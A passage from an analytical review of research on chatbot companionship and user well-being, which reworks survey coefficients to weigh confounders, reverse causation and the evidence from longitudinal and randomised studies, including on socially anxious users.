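The link between chatbot companionship and lower well-being was not detectably stronger or weaker among people with small social circles (interaction 0.07, p = 0.51). Companionship did not appear to make up for having few friends or to do extra harm to people who had few.

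A small circle could itself explain some of the link. Each standard deviation of extra network size lowered the share of people who used chatbots mainly for companionship by about 0.03, and this share was 0.118 overall. The average difference in network size between companionship users and others was therefore roughly

0.03 / (0.118 × 0.882) ≈ 0.29

standard deviations. A standard deviation of network size went with about 0.49 points of well-being, so companionship users would score about 0.29 × 0.49 ≈ 0.14 points lower even if chatbots had no effect at all. This leaves most of the 0.48 points unexplained, but network size is only one of many possible common causes. Depression and social anxiety could each lower well-being and make a chatbot's company more attractive, and the survey did not measure social anxiety. Unhappiness could also come first and lead people to seek a companion.

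The association was stronger among companionship users who used chatbots more intensively or disclosed more to them. People who feel worse may talk longer and confide more, so these patterns do not by themselves show that heavier use or greater disclosure does more harm. Many of the most revealing conversations concerned distress or suicidal thoughts, which probably existed before the chatbot had much effect on the user's social life. Neither pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions.

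Another result has two opposite readings. The link between a large social network and well-being was weaker among intensive chatbot users (interaction −0.11), and Zhang and colleagues suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the same coefficient also means that intensive use went with higher well-being most strongly among people with small networks. For someone one standard deviation below or above the average in network size, the coefficients for intensive use were:

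below: 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36

above: 0.25 − 0.11 = 0.14

On this reading, chatbots help people with few friends more than people with many. A single survey isn't enough to tell which of the two readings is right, or whether either is.

### Following users over time

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), by much of the same team, followed users over time. People who were more socially engaged with chatbots tended to remain so, and sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being. The researchers tested whether less contact with people partly explained this link and concluded that it might. This is better evidence that chatbots replace human contact than a single survey could provide, but people whose friendships were already fading might both keep using a chatbot and see fewer people.

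*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated made more social use of chatbots four months later, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Greater social use also predicted greater isolation later. But Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted connection. The evidence that feeling disconnected leads people to use chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse effect.

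### Small requests and socially anxious users

The contact that AI assistants replace may be unusually important for socially anxious people. Most people think little of asking a colleague how to use a spreadsheet, but someone who fears seeming stupid may dread it. If they ask an assistant instead, they lose a small chance to practise facing that fear.

But without the assistant, someone that anxious might search the web rather than ask a colleague, in which case giving it up would not increase their contact with other people. The average increase in contact that Zhao and colleagues found could therefore be larger or smaller among anxious users.

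Of the three randomised studies, only Guingrich and Graziano's reported on a vulnerable subgroup. It compared 31 Replika users who scored worse on loneliness, neuroticism, self-esteem, social health and mental health with the other 47. The more vulnerable users did not report a greater impact on their social lives (p = 0.40). This result offers little guidance because the groups were too small to rule out a considerable difference, and this kind of vulnerability is not the same as social anxiety.
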